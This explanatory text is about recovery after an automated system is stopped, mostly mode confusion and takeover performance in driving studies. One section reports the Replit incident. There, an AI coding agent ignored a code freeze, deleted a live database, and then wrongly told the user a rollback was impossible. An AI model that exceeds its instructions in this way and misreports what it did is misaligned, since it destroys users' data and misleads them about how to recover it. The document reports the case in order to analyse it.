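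| What remains after the stop | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| 120 customers at £12 and 80 at £10 | Undo the changes by setting the 120 back to £10 |
| 40 emails that the mail program is still sending | Cancel those that have not left |
| 80 emails already delivered | Compensate by sending a correction to those 80 customers |
| Charges scheduled for midnight | Cancel them |
| A password or access key that still works | Revoke it if the agent no longer needs it |

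*Undoing* an action restores the earlier state, while *compensating* for it means taking a new action to reduce its effects when the earlier state cannot be restored. The company can return a database record to £10 and leave no trace outside its own logs. It cannot take back an email that a customer has read. It can send a correction, but the customer may have cancelled their subscription before it arrives.

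The four-part description of a machine's state after an override also applies here. The half-changed records correspond to the vehicle's position, the mail program is an active function, the access key is a stored setting, and the midnight charges are a pending action. Pressing stop changed none of them, as disengaging the autopilots at Nagoya did not move the stabiliser.

The order of the repairs matters too. The mail program keeps sending while the user reads through the database, so the user should deal with the queue first. A user in a hurry might restore the whole database from last night's backup, but this would also erase every order customers have placed since.

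Resuming the task can cause further damage. If the user corrects the price and tells the agent to start again, it will email the first 80 customers again unless it has a record of who has already received a message. The wording of the instruction can also matter, because setting the price to £12 twice does no harm, but adding £2 twice would charge 120 customers £14.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding company, gave a user wrong information about whether he could undo its mistake. The user, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and was building an app with the agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives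 and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was false. LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* reproduces a post by Lemkin, dated 18 July, saying that "the rollback did work", but Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Lemkin's post is the better evidence, since he did the recovery.

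The agent's false answer does not show an intention to deceive, though SaaStr describes it as a lie. SaaStr also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and a language model can answer confidently on a subject it has no information about. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's public quick-start guide, which already said that a rollback included database changes.

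Lemkin had to learn the state of the system from the agent that had just failed. If he had accepted its answer, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand when he could have restored it. In *Remediation*, an essay on repairing agents' mistakes, Vanlightly considers it lucky that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway.

The guide also shows that a rollback discards every change since the saved state, including the user's own edits and the context of the conversation with the agent. A user could therefore lose good work and a record of what the agent did. Copying that record first would make it easier to check whether anything outside the project, such as an email, still needs compensating for. Lemkin recovered but still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, though the app was only a demonstration.

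The code freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and by SaaStr's account nothing in Replit's system could enforce it. A user who declares a freeze and then relaxes has a kind of mode confusion, because they believe the system is in a mode that it does not have. Lemkin's repeated warnings suggest that he had stopped trusting the freeze well before the deletion.

All of this evidence comes from one user's experience and press reports about it. SaaStr's account omits how long Lemkin took to discover the deletion, how long he believed recovery was impossible, and how he checked that the restored data was complete. Without those two durations, nobody can compare his recovery with a driver's. A single case also cannot show how often users misjudge the state in which an agent has left a task, or how often resuming a task repeats steps already completed.

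Replit responded by separating the development database from the one that serves live customers, and by adding a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. According to *Development and production*, Replit's guide to the new arrangement, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so a similar mistake should no longer reach live data directly. But both databases use a setting called DATABASE_URL, whose value depends on where the program is running, so a person who takes over from the agent and types a command still has to know which database they are connected to.

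## How confusion is measured

Someone who takes over from Replit's agent and types a command may think the program is writing to the development database when it is writing to the live one. To establish that this person is confused, an observer needs time-stamped records of which database the program was using and which one the person thought it was using. The time stamps matter because beliefs about a machine can change within seconds. The motorway driver was wrong from the sixth second to the ninth, but would probably have described the car's behaviour correctly if a researcher had asked about it at the next service station.

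Researchers can usually get a record of what the machine was doing from flight recorders or vehicle logs. To learn what the operator believed, they have to ask or infer it from the operator's actions. But asking can change the belief, and different beliefs can lead to the same action.

Researchers also differ over what counts as confusion. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* separates mode confusion, a false belief, from mode error, a wrong action. Counting errors therefore misses confused drivers who happen to do the right thing. In their on-road study in Gothenburg, Kim and colleagues used "mode confusion" more broadly, to include drivers who know the mode but are unsure of their own responsibilities. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, knew of no standard way to measure whether drivers are aware of the mode. Their *Systematic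 Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* was still a work in progress in April 2026.

### Asking people what they believe

The most direct method is to interrupt a simulation and question the participant, as in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s for pilots in simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks what was around them, what it meant and what was about to happen. The experimenter then compares the answers with the state of the simulation at the freeze and usually reports the share that were right. To measure mode confusion, the experimenter can ask whether the car was steering itself.

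SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, tested a way to measure mode confusion in a virtual-reality driving simulator. For *Who is driving?* (de Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025), the researchers searched the manuals of two production cars and owners' online discussions for situations likely to confuse a driver. They rebuilt these situations in the simulator and froze it to ask participants about the mode. The results were promising, according to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from TNO, another Dutch research institute. SWOV's aim was to find out whether the method works, so the study does not estimate how many drivers are confused on the road.

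A wrong answer after a freeze can also come from poor memory. Someone who relies on glancing at the mode icon may not remember the mode once the experimenter blanks the icon. A right answer may be a guess, which succeeds half the time if the only choices are "on" and "off". The first freeze also shows participants what the experimenter is interested in, so they may watch the icon more closely before the next one. The method can't be used on a real motorway because the traffic can't be paused.

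The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, leaves the task running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks whether the participant is ready for a question, waits for a yes, and asks it. The time the participant takes to say yes measures workload, and the time from the question to a correct answer measures awareness. The reasoning is that someone who knows where to find a fact is more aware than someone who has to search for it, even if neither has memorised it.

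This makes SPAM fairer to a driver who uses the display, but it can also clear up the confusion it is meant to measure. Suppose an experimenter asks the motorway driver at the seventh second whether the car is steering. The driver glances at the grey icon, says no and takes hold of the wheel. The answer is right but a little slow, and a driver who knew all along but was busy with a bend would answer just as slowly. An eye tracker would help tell them apart by showing whether the driver looked at the icon before answering, although a driver who already knew might also look to check.

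Something similar seems to have happened in Wilson and colleagues' 2020 on-road study of a Tesla Model S. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, drivers seldom discovered from the display that they had the mode wrong. They more often realized it because the researchers prompted them or the car did something unexpected. One 51-year-old man noticed that he had to steer to follow the lane, and only then saw that the large blue Autopilot icon was missing. Without researchers in the car, some of these drivers would presumably have stayed confused longer.

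A cheaper method is a questionnaire after the drive, in which people rate how well they understood the mode, how clear the display was or how confident they felt. Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* that people cannot detect their own misconceptions, so a driver who is wrong but confident will report excellent understanding. Factual questions avoid this problem because researchers can check the answers against the car's actual rules. The survey of 838 drivers used such questions, but the answers show what people generally expect of a car, not what they believe at a particular moment. Answers given after a drive also depend on memory, and answering the same questions before and after can itself improve people's knowledge.

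In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever goes through their minds as they drive. Researchers transcribe the remarks, sort them by theme and match them to video of the driver and the controls. They don't have to mention modes, so they reveal less about what they are studying than they would with a direct question, and they can find misunderstandings they had not thought to ask about. The Gothenburg study combined this method with interviews after the drive. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) used the same methods and traced many errors to what drivers already believed about automation, whichever display they were using. It appears to be a second analysis of the same trial rather than a new sample.

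Thinking aloud can miss confusion because people rarely mention what they take for granted. A driver who wrongly assumes the car is steering has no reason to say so, and researchers can't distinguish their silence from that of a driver who knows it isn't. A remark such as "what's it doing?" may mean that the driver has lost track of the mode, or that they know the mode and dislike how the car is steering. Kurpiers and colleagues add that having to talk may change people's thoughts and interfere with their driving.

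### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Eye trackers let researchers record where a driver looks without asking the driver questions. Researchers usually score this as the share of time spent looking at the road, the mirrors, the instruments or something unrelated to driving. A driver who looks away for a long time in partial automation, which requires constant supervision, may think the car is in conditional automation, which does not.

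Plum and Shi explain why it is risky to infer confusion from a driver's behavior. A driver using partial automation who picks up the phone to answer a spouse's text may wrongly believe that the car is responsible for driving, or may know that they should be watching the road and decide to answer anyway. A confused driver may also keep watching the road, by chance or because the car's display prompts them to.

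How strongly texting indicates confusion depends on how many confused drivers text and how many other drivers do. In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers using partial automation, 10 think it is conditional automation. Eight of those 10 send a text, and so do 18 of the other 90, so only eight of the 26 drivers who text, or 31 per cent, are confused. A researcher who treated texting as proof of confusion would wrongly count the other 18 as confused and miss the two confused drivers who did not text.

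Physiological signals are even weaker evidence of what a driver believes. Researchers record heart rate, heart rate variability or skin conductance and compare the readings with a calm baseline. A rise suggests stress or mental effort, but heavy traffic can cause the same rise. A driver who is confident in a mistaken belief may be completely relaxed, so the signal is more likely to mark the surprise when the confusion ends than the confusion itself. In a related method, researchers give drivers an extra task and check whether they get worse at it, but this too mainly measures workload.

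The most persuasive behavioural evidence of confusion is an action that makes sense only if the person holds a particular false belief, such as letting go of the wheel when nothing else is steering. Researchers count these actions and divide by the number of opportunities to take them. But few actions have only one explanation. In 2017 Endsley published a diary of her six months driving a Tesla Model S. The car sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes, and the lever for cruise control and Autosteer was directly below the turn-signal lever. Van der Ploeg and colleagues present this as mode confusion, yet a driver can know which mode is active and still move the wrong lever.

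Slow reactions are weak evidence of confusion. Van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that mode confusion, like workload and distraction, is a construct that researchers cannot observe directly. A late or inappropriate response may come from any of the three. A driver who takes four seconds to respond when the automation stops may have thought it was still running, or may have been talking to a passenger.

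A correct response can also hide a false belief. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* (Witt, Raisch and colleagues), 20 people drove on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, using a simulated system that steered while they kept their hands off the wheel. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the shoulder, first with an urgent warning and later without one. In the 18 drives with usable video, drivers put their hands on the wheel or began steering 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the drift began. All of them steered back, although the safety driver sometimes helped steady the car after a strong reaction.

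In interviews afterwards, several of these drivers said that the system was responsible for driving, or that they did not need to watch the road constantly, even though the car had twice started to leave its lane. Their reactions alone would not have revealed these beliefs. The reactions were also a weak test of belief, because the safety driver triggered the drifts only when the person was attentive, and anyone who sees the car heading for a concrete wall will probably grab the wheel, whoever they think is responsible.

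### Combining knowledge and behaviour

Kurpiers and colleagues, who worked at BMW, proposed measuring knowledge and behaviour in the same people so that each could help explain the other. Their knowledge test, which drivers take before and after the drive, has five parts. Drivers rate how well they understand each system on a seven-point scale, then state its two main features in their own words, which the examiner marks against a list. Given a series of statements, they decide which system each one describes or whether it is true. They also identify the icons and explain how to switch each system on and off.

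Participants get used to the car in a simulator, then drive in turn manually, with partial automation, with conditional automation, and with partial automation again. Kurpiers and colleagues recommend eight to ten minutes for each automated stretch, long enough for people to get used to the system without becoming tired. The automation works perfectly until the end, when the car fails to follow a bend and gives no warning. If the driver does not intervene, the car leaves the road or hits the barrier.

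The main behavioural score is the *attention ratio*, the percentage of each stretch that the driver spends looking at areas relevant to driving. A driver who understands the modes should watch the road about as much in partial automation as in manual driving, and may watch it less in conditional automation. The second partly automated stretch shows confusion most clearly, because a driver who still thinks the car is responsible will keep looking away. If someone watches the road for 80 per cent of the manual drive, 78 per cent of the first partly automated stretch and 50 per cent of the second, the stretch in between has changed how they supervise the car.

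The knowledge test then helps to explain the change. If the driver wrongly says that partial automation will always warn them, a false belief is a good explanation. If they answer everything correctly, they may have trusted the system too much or been bored. Using both measures works considerably better than using either alone. Plum and Shi, who are concerned with alternative explanations, favour combining measures for this reason.

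The method can still miss confusion just after a mode change, when it matters most. The knowledge tests come before and after the drive, and the attention ratio averages behaviour over several minutes. A driver could know all the rules, mistake the mode for ten seconds after a change and still get nearly full marks. The failure at the bend may reveal the mistake, but a slow response there could have any of the explanations that van der Ploeg and colleagues list. Repeating the test may also teach people the answers, a problem that Kurpiers and colleagues themselves raise about repeated interviews. To find short periods of confusion, researchers also need time-stamped answers about particular functions.

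### A scoring example

Suppose a driver in a simulator is using lane centring and adaptive cruise control, and steering cancels lane centring until the driver switches it back on. The driver swerves around an object. Four times afterwards, an experimenter asks whether the car is steering, whether it is holding its set speed, whether it would brake for a slower vehicle ahead, and how sure the driver is of each answer. According to the log, lane centring is off throughout and the other two functions are on.

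| Time after the driver first steers | Is the car steering? (log: off) | Is it holding its speed? (log: on) | Would it brake? (log: on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Off, sure | Off, unsure (wrong) | On, sure |
| 6 s | On, sure (wrong) | Off, sure (wrong) | On, unsure |
| 10 s | On, sure (wrong) | On, sure | On, sure |
| 14 s | Off, sure | On, sure | On, sure |

Four of the 12 answers were wrong, an error rate of 33 per cent. The driver was sure of three of those four, so 75 per cent of the errors were confident. Confidence matters because a driver who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look at the icon or keep hold of the wheel, as an unsure driver probably would.

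Confidence also helps distinguish false beliefs from guesses. If the driver had no false beliefs and guessed whenever they did not know, about half the guesses would be right, so four wrong answers would imply roughly eight guesses. That is hard to reconcile with a driver who was unsure only twice. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer would help further, although some people will still guess.

The time until the driver's belief matches the log can only be given as a range. The driver's belief about speed became correct between 6 and 10 seconds, and their belief about steering between 10 and 14 seconds. Recovery time should be measured to the point when an answer becomes correct and stays correct. The driver answered correctly about steering at 2 seconds, while they were turning the wheel, but answered incorrectly once they expected the car to take over again. Measuring to the first correct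 answer would wrongly give a recovery time of 2 seconds for steering.

Asking more often would narrow the range, but each question also prompts the driver to look at the display. Researchers can avoid this by asking each driver only once and varying the moment. With 60 drivers, they could freeze the simulator at 2, 6, 10 or 14 seconds, with 15 drivers assigned to each time. This would show what share of drivers was wrong at each moment, but not how long any one driver stayed wrong.

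The error rate also combines mistakes with different consequences. The driver twice believed that steering was on when it was off. Nobody is steering in that case, which is how the motorway driver crossed the line. The driver also twice believed that speed control was off when it was on. The vehicle then does something the driver doesn't expect, such as accelerating when they steer out from behind a van.

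Two of the four answers about functions that were off were wrong, as were two of the eight about functions that were on. The number of errors was the same, but the error rates were 50% and 25%, so researchers should report the two rates separately. They should also report each function separately, because a driver who wrongly thinks automatic braking is off will often leave a larger gap, while one who wrongly thinks automatic steering is on may go off the road.

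Twelve answers from one driver are not equivalent to one answer from each of 12 drivers. If a driver is wrong about the steering at six seconds and again at ten, both errors probably come from the same belief, so counting them separately measures how long the belief lasted more than how common it is.

### What TNO found in a production BMW

Van der Ploeg and colleagues examined whether the authorities that approve new cars could check for likely causes of mode confusion. They borrowed an approach from the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns dangers that arise when a system works as designed. Their test car was a BMW 740d with modes ranging from manual driving to Personal Pilot, a form of conditional automation for motorway queues at up to 60 km/h.

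Before driving the car on roads around Düsseldorf, the team used the owner's manual to draw a diagram of its modes and the events that switch it from one to another. For two of these mode changes, they also drew every signal that should pass between the car, the display and the driver. They then considered what would happen if the receiver of each signal missed it, noticed it but did not interpret it, or misinterpreted it.

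The car's hands-off mode came on only when the driver let go of the wheel, after the display showed that the mode was ready. The team had expected the mode to switch itself on, because the manual said the car "automatically offered" it when conditions were right. This misunderstanding seems fairly harmless, because a driver who thought the mode was already on would let go of the wheel and so switch it on, but it shows that a careful reader of the manual can misunderstand how the car works.

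A second misunderstanding was potentially more serious. Personal Pilot had been active for only a few seconds when the slow traffic sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. The gap ahead was growing, so the driver pushed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. During Personal Pilot, the accelerator works only if the driver is holding the wheel, which is consistent with the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping. The driver's hands were touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect them. Once he gripped it properly, he could drive off.

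The driver said at the time that the car "would not accelerate", which is good evidence that he had expected the pedal to work. He apparently thought he had taken control while the automation was still on. His haste may explain why he reached for the pedal before the wheel, but it does not explain the remark. Other test drivers, who did not have a gap opening in front of them, took hold of the wheel and had no trouble.

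The records of this event differ slightly, even though researchers and cameras were in the car. According to the main text of the report, the driver touched the wheel lightly, but according to the 14:08 entry in the test log, he didn't touch it at all. The difference matters little here because the car ignored the pedal either way, but it could matter to anyone trying to establish whether the driver had misunderstood the rule or thought he was already following it.

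In another drive, the car was approaching roadworks at about 25 km/h when a message said that Personal Pilot was ending soon. It gave no countdown, and the driver took it as an early reminder. The takeover request then came suddenly, but the driver was watching the road and responded promptly. The driver knew which mode was active but was wrong about how long it would last. Asking about the current mode would not have revealed this mistake, so a good set of questions should also cover what the machine is about to do.

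Van der Ploeg and colleagues ran the trial to find possible causes of confusion, and they report incidents rather than rates. They acknowledge that an assessor's experience can bias this kind of test. They also doubt that their list of situations was complete, since the accelerator problem appeared only because traffic sped up just after Personal Pilot came on.

### Searching the design before anyone drives it

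A computer can search more thoroughly than a team testing on the road for sequences of inputs that leave the user mistaken about the machine's state. The analyst writes two sets of rules, one for how the machine changes state and one for how the user thinks it does. The computer starts from a state in which the two agree, applies every possible input to both, and looks for a sequence after which they disagree.

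In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), Rushby applied *model checking*, in which software explores every reachable state of a system, to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner and a simple model of what a pilot would expect from it. The software found a sequence in which the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at a chosen altitude but it continues past it, a problem that had already surprised real crews.

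*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) describes a way to check whether the display and manual give users enough information for a specified task. Users don't need to know everything the machine is doing, so the method looks for mismatches between the machine's behavior and the user's understanding of it that affect the task. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) similarly limits the comparison to what matters for safety. Van der Ploeg and colleagues base their definition of mode confusion on this second paper and give three causes: misperceiving what the system is doing, not knowing how it works, and misjudging what that means for safety.

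A small search is easy to do by hand. In the resume-rule car from the earlier table of states and inputs, steering only pauses lane centring, but braking turns everything off. The machine has three states relevant to steering, with lane centring on, paused or off. A driver might have a simpler model with only two states, "the car steers" and "I steer". This driver knows that turning the wheel or braking puts them in charge of steering, and has learned from experience that the car takes over again when they relax their grip.

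The four inputs are turning the wheel, relaxing the grip, braking and accelerating. The search begins with lane centring on and the driver believing the car is steering.

| Machine and driver's belief before | Input | Machine and driver's belief after | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, "the car steers" | Turn the wheel | Paused, "I steer" | Yes |
| On, "the car steers" | Brake | Off, "I steer" | Yes |
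| On, "the car steers" | Relax grip or accelerate | No change | Yes |
| Paused, "I steer" | Relax grip | On, "the car steers" | Yes |
| Paused, "I steer" | Brake | Off, "I steer" | Yes |
| Paused, "I steer" | Turn the wheel or accelerate | No change | Yes |
| Off, "I steer" | Turn the wheel, brake or accelerate | No change | Yes |
| Off, "I steer" | Relax grip | Off, "the car steers" | No |

Only one of the 12 combinations produces a disagreement, and the shortest way to reach it is to brake and then relax the grip. The resume-rule driver reached it by braking during a swerve, but a driver could also reach it after tapping the brake to let another car in. The disagreement arises because "paused" and "off" are the same in the driver's model. The difference has no effect while the driver is steering, so they have no reason to notice it until they stop steering.

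A person can check every combination of three machine states and two beliefs in a few minutes. A machine with 12 independent on/off functions has 4,096 states, even before counting the user's beliefs, so analysts use software.

The result depends on the model of the driver. If the same driver moved to a car that follows the cancel rule, the search would find a disagreement after the driver turns the wheel and relaxes their grip, as happened on the motorway. A driver who had only used that car would probably have a different model, and the search might find nothing. Analysts can base the model on a manual, training material or interviews, but they cannot find a disagreement caused by a belief they have not thought of.

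The search also cannot predict how many drivers hold the belief, how often they will brake and relax their grip, or whether they will notice the icon before the car drifts. It does not distinguish a disagreement that lasts half a second from one that lasts a minute. But it gives researchers a specific moment to test. They can pause a simulator just after the driver brakes and relaxes their grip, and ask the driver whether the car is steering.

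## How recovery quality is measured in tests

Researchers can test what a driver knows by pausing the simulator and asking whether the car is steering. A full test of recovery also has to judge how well the driver handled the car, which takeover time alone doesn't measure.

### Two drivers with the same takeover time

Anna and Ben are each travelling at 30 metres a second in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway when their cars signal them to take over. Roadworks block the lane 240 metres ahead, eight seconds away. In the left lane, a car is 24 metres behind and gaining six metres every second. Both drivers make their first input after two seconds.

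Anna checks her mirror, then brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds. The faster car passes, and she moves into the left lane over the next four seconds. Ben steers left without looking and changes lanes in two seconds. The driver behind him starts braking with three metres to spare and needs about 6 m/s² to avoid hitting him. Ben overshoots the middle of the lane and corrects several times. Half a minute after the request, both cars are steady. Anna knows she is steering, but Ben, who still has his hands on the wheel, thinks the automation came back on after the lane change.

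| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2 s | 2 s |
| Minimum time to collision with the roadworks | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Peak braking | 3 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.9 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Stabilisation time | 9 s | 14 s |
| Knows what the car is doing after 30 s | Yes | No |

The two drivers have the same takeover time, and Ben looks better on the next two measures, although he nearly caused a crash.

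Drivers can respond later but better, so measuring only takeover time can make an improvement look like a decline. Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, cite an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers with more time available reacted later but with lower accelerations.

Researchers use different end points to measure takeover time. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 experiments in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and list ten end points. Some researchers stopped timing when the steering wheel had turned a quarter of a degree, and others when it had turned ten degrees. If a driver turns the wheel at ten degrees a second, that choice changes the measured takeover time by about a second.

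### The common measures and what they miss

| Measure | How to calculate it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed | s |
| Peak longitudinal acceleration | Largest change of speed per unit of time, Δv/Δt, with braking reported separately | m/s² |
| Peak lateral acceleration | Largest value of v²/R, where v is the speed and R is the radius of the car's path | m/s² |
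| Standard deviation of lane position | √[Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1)], where the yᵢ are n recorded positions across the road and ȳ is their mean | m |
| Steering reversals | Number of times the wheel turns at least a set angle one way and then at least that angle back, ÷ duration | per minute |
| Stabilisation time | Time at which control enters the driver's normal band and stays there for a set period − time of first input | s |

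Minimum time to collision is the shortest time the car had left before it would have hit the obstacle if nobody had braked or steered any further. The usual calculation assumes constant speeds and considers only the obstacle ahead. Ben's 4.7 seconds therefore doesn't account for the car behind him, and Anna's 2.3 seconds is lower partly because she let that car pass. The measure can also miss a danger straight ahead. If a driver follows two metres behind a lorry at the same speed, no time to collision can be calculated because the gap isn't closing.

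A longer minimum time to collision is not always better. In their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out that drivers often achieve a long minimum by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. Abrupt braking may also endanger anyone following closely.

Peak acceleration measures how hard the driver steered, braked or sped up. Researchers usually treat a low value as a sign of good control, but a driver sometimes has to brake hard to avoid a crash. Suppose a lorry has stopped 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, with traffic on both sides. Stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least 6.4 m/s² (the speed squared divided by twice the distance). A driver who brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² hits the lorry at about 73 km/h. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, by Galaske,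 Farid and Bengler, describes a similar situation in a BMW simulator study, where oncoming traffic left braking as the only way to avoid an obstacle. Penalising strong braking in that study would have given better scores to the drivers who crashed.

Some researchers combine braking and sideways acceleration into one figure, normally the square root of the sum of their squares. Cao and colleagues describe the combined figure as a geometric mean, but a literal geometric mean would be zero for an emergency stop in a straight line, because the sideways acceleration is zero.

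The standard deviation of lane position was one of the most common measures in a review of 71 papers, appearing in 19 of them. It measures how much a car wanders, so a car that stays 80 centimetres off centre throughout scores a perfect zero. A deliberate lane change also counts as wandering. If a car spends half the recording in the middle of one 3.5-metre lane and half in the middle of the next, the standard deviation is about 1.75 metres, however well the driver steers. Researchers can avoid this by starting the calculation after the lane change, but then they leave out the hardest part of the manoeuvre.

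The number of steering reversals counted depends on the threshold, the minimum angle a turn must reach to be included. Suppose a driver turns the wheel 3 degrees left, 4 degrees right, 2.5 degrees left and 1.5 degrees right. A threshold of one degree gives three reversals, two degrees gives two, and three degrees gives one. A low count can mean that the driver is steering smoothly or hardly steering.

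Stabilisation time covers more of the recovery than the other measures, but the driving experiments showed that it depends on the band, the required period and the road. It also cannot distinguish Ben from a driver who knows that the automation is off, because Ben's car is steady too.

### Rating the whole takeover from video

Experts watching a video of a takeover can consider details that no single measure captures, such as an empty lane or a missed glance. Naujoks and colleagues at the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences and BMW developed the take-over controllability (TOC) rating so that experts could rate takeovers from video. They adapted it from a method for judging manual driving that other researchers had used to assess novices and people under the influence of drugs.

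The video should show the road from above and from the driver's seat, the car's display, and the driver's hands and feet. A view of the driver's face is optional. The video should also have sound, partly because the driver's remarks may explain a strange action. Raters watch a clip that starts at or just before the takeover request and ends at a time the experimenter set in advance. They then work down a list of questions and stop at the first "yes", which determines the range of the rating.

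| Question | Examples | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Was the situation uncontrollable? | Collision, leaving the road, skidding | 10 |
| Did it endanger anyone? | Near crash, or a dangerously small gap to another vehicle | 7–9 |
| Were there driving errors? | Braking too late, drifting over a lane marking, changing lanes without looking | 4–6 |
| Were there imprecisions? | Jerky steering, one hand on the wheel, hesitation over how to switch off | 2–3 |
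| None of these | | 1 |

Within each range, the rating depends on how serious and frequent the problems were. Raters record errors under headings for braking, speed and distance, lane keeping, lane changes, signalling and mirror checks, operation of the car, and facial expression. Ben would probably get an 8 or a 9 because of the car behind him, while Anna might get a 1 or a 2. The student in the German test-track experiment, who swerved around the inflatable car one-handed without checking the side mirrors, would probably have scored at least 4 despite taking over slightly faster than average.

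The TOC rating applies to the driver, the car and the situation together. If a request comes so late that the driver can only brake hard, raters still record an error, even if nobody could have done better. This is useful to a manufacturer that wants to know whether people can cope with its system, since a design that forces everyone to brake hard is a bad one, but it makes the rating a poor guide to the driver's skill. *Rating of Take-Over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving Using an Expert-Rating System* (2019), a simulator study, applied the rating to 66 people who had done one of two tasks meant to affect their fatigue. Takeovers were poor with either task, but the drivers may have been bad at taking over, or the situation may have been too hard.

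Judging whether a situation was dangerous is partly subjective. Naujoks and colleagues consider this an advantage because raters can adapt to each scenario. They provide training videos to make the ratings reproducible, but researchers still need to check in each study that raters agree.

The percentage of clips on which raters agree can be misleading when dangerous takeovers are rare. Suppose two raters watch the same 100 clips and each rate ten takeovers as dangerous, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 clips, although each disagrees with half of the other's dangerous ratings. If each had picked ten clips at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, is only 0.44 here.

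Choosing experienced people does not solve this. Galaske and colleagues compared 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments with 33 people who had little or no experience of driver assistance. Everyone drove through eight critical situations in the simulator and rated how disturbing each was. The spread of ratings differed significantly between the groups in only one situation. The experts' typical rating was higher in all eight, but significantly so in only three. Participants rated their own experience on a simple scale, without the TOC categories or training, so the result is only weak evidence about trained TOC raters. It does suggest that any agreement between trained raters would come from the categories and training rather than from professional experience.

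The rating also depends on when the clip ends. If Ben takes his hands off the wheel at 35 seconds and drifts out of his lane, a 20-second clip will not show it.

### Adding the measures into one score

An easier way to combine measures is to convert each one to a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Radlmayr, Ratter and colleagues (2019) proposed a score of this general kind, the Take-Over Performance Score (TOPS), in *Take-Overs in Level 3 Automated Driving*. Researchers still disagree about how to measure takeover quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of it and no accepted criterion among them.

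Choosing the weights is the hard part. The following score is invented and is not the TOPS formula. It rates each of three measures from zero to one. A minimum time to collision of five seconds, no braking and no sideways acceleration each score one. Braking at 10 m/s² scores zero on its measure, as does sideways acceleration of 5 m/s².

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.46 | 0.94 |
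| Braking | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Total, equal weights | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Total, sideways acceleration counted twice | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Ben scores better with equal weights, and Anna scores better if sideways acceleration counts double. Neither result is well founded, because none of the three measures includes the car behind Ben, and changing the weights can't fix that omission.

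When a test combines several measures into one score, their weights determine whether the score mostly describes the driver or the situation. *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Radlmayr, 2020) combined data from two simulator experiments and estimated how much each measure varied between individuals. Takeover time and braking depended strongly on the person, while time to collision and sideways acceleration hardly did. The traffic situation strongly affected takeover performance in both experiments. A score based mainly on takeover time and braking would therefore be more useful for comparing drivers, while one based on time to collision would mostly reflect how difficult the scenario was.

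Liang and colleagues suggest a score that includes drivers' ratings of workload, comfort and satisfaction, with weights based on the design goal or the participants' preferences. One reason to keep these ratings separate from performance measures is that, in another of Radlmayr's experiments, drivers reported feeling safer and more satisfied when the display showed why they had to take over, but their takeover performance did not change. A combined score would have risen, which a manufacturer could have mistaken for safer driving.

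### Comparing the driver with the best available path

Whether hard braking is a good response depends on the situation, so researchers can compare what the driver did with what the situation required. They can calculate the required response with a trajectory planner, the kind of software that automated cars use to choose a path. The researchers give the planner the same road, speed and traffic that the driver had. It tries many combinations of braking and steering and rejects those that break limits such as the edge of the road. It scores the rest, adding points for making progress and keeping clear of other vehicles and subtracting points for harsh movements, then selects the path with the highest total.

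If the best path in Anna and Ben's situation brakes at 2 m/s², just enough to let the faster car go by, then Anna braked 1 m/s² more than necessary and Ben 2 m/s² less. The target is the best path's braking, so the comparison counts Ben's lack of braking against him, whereas the invented score gave him full marks for it.

The points system is the weak part of this method. A planner that gets many points for progress may choose an assertive path, while one that loses many points for braking may slow down early. Either path may be safe, so a driver should not lose marks merely for choosing the one the planner did not. The researcher has to test whether small changes in the points alter the ranking of the drivers.

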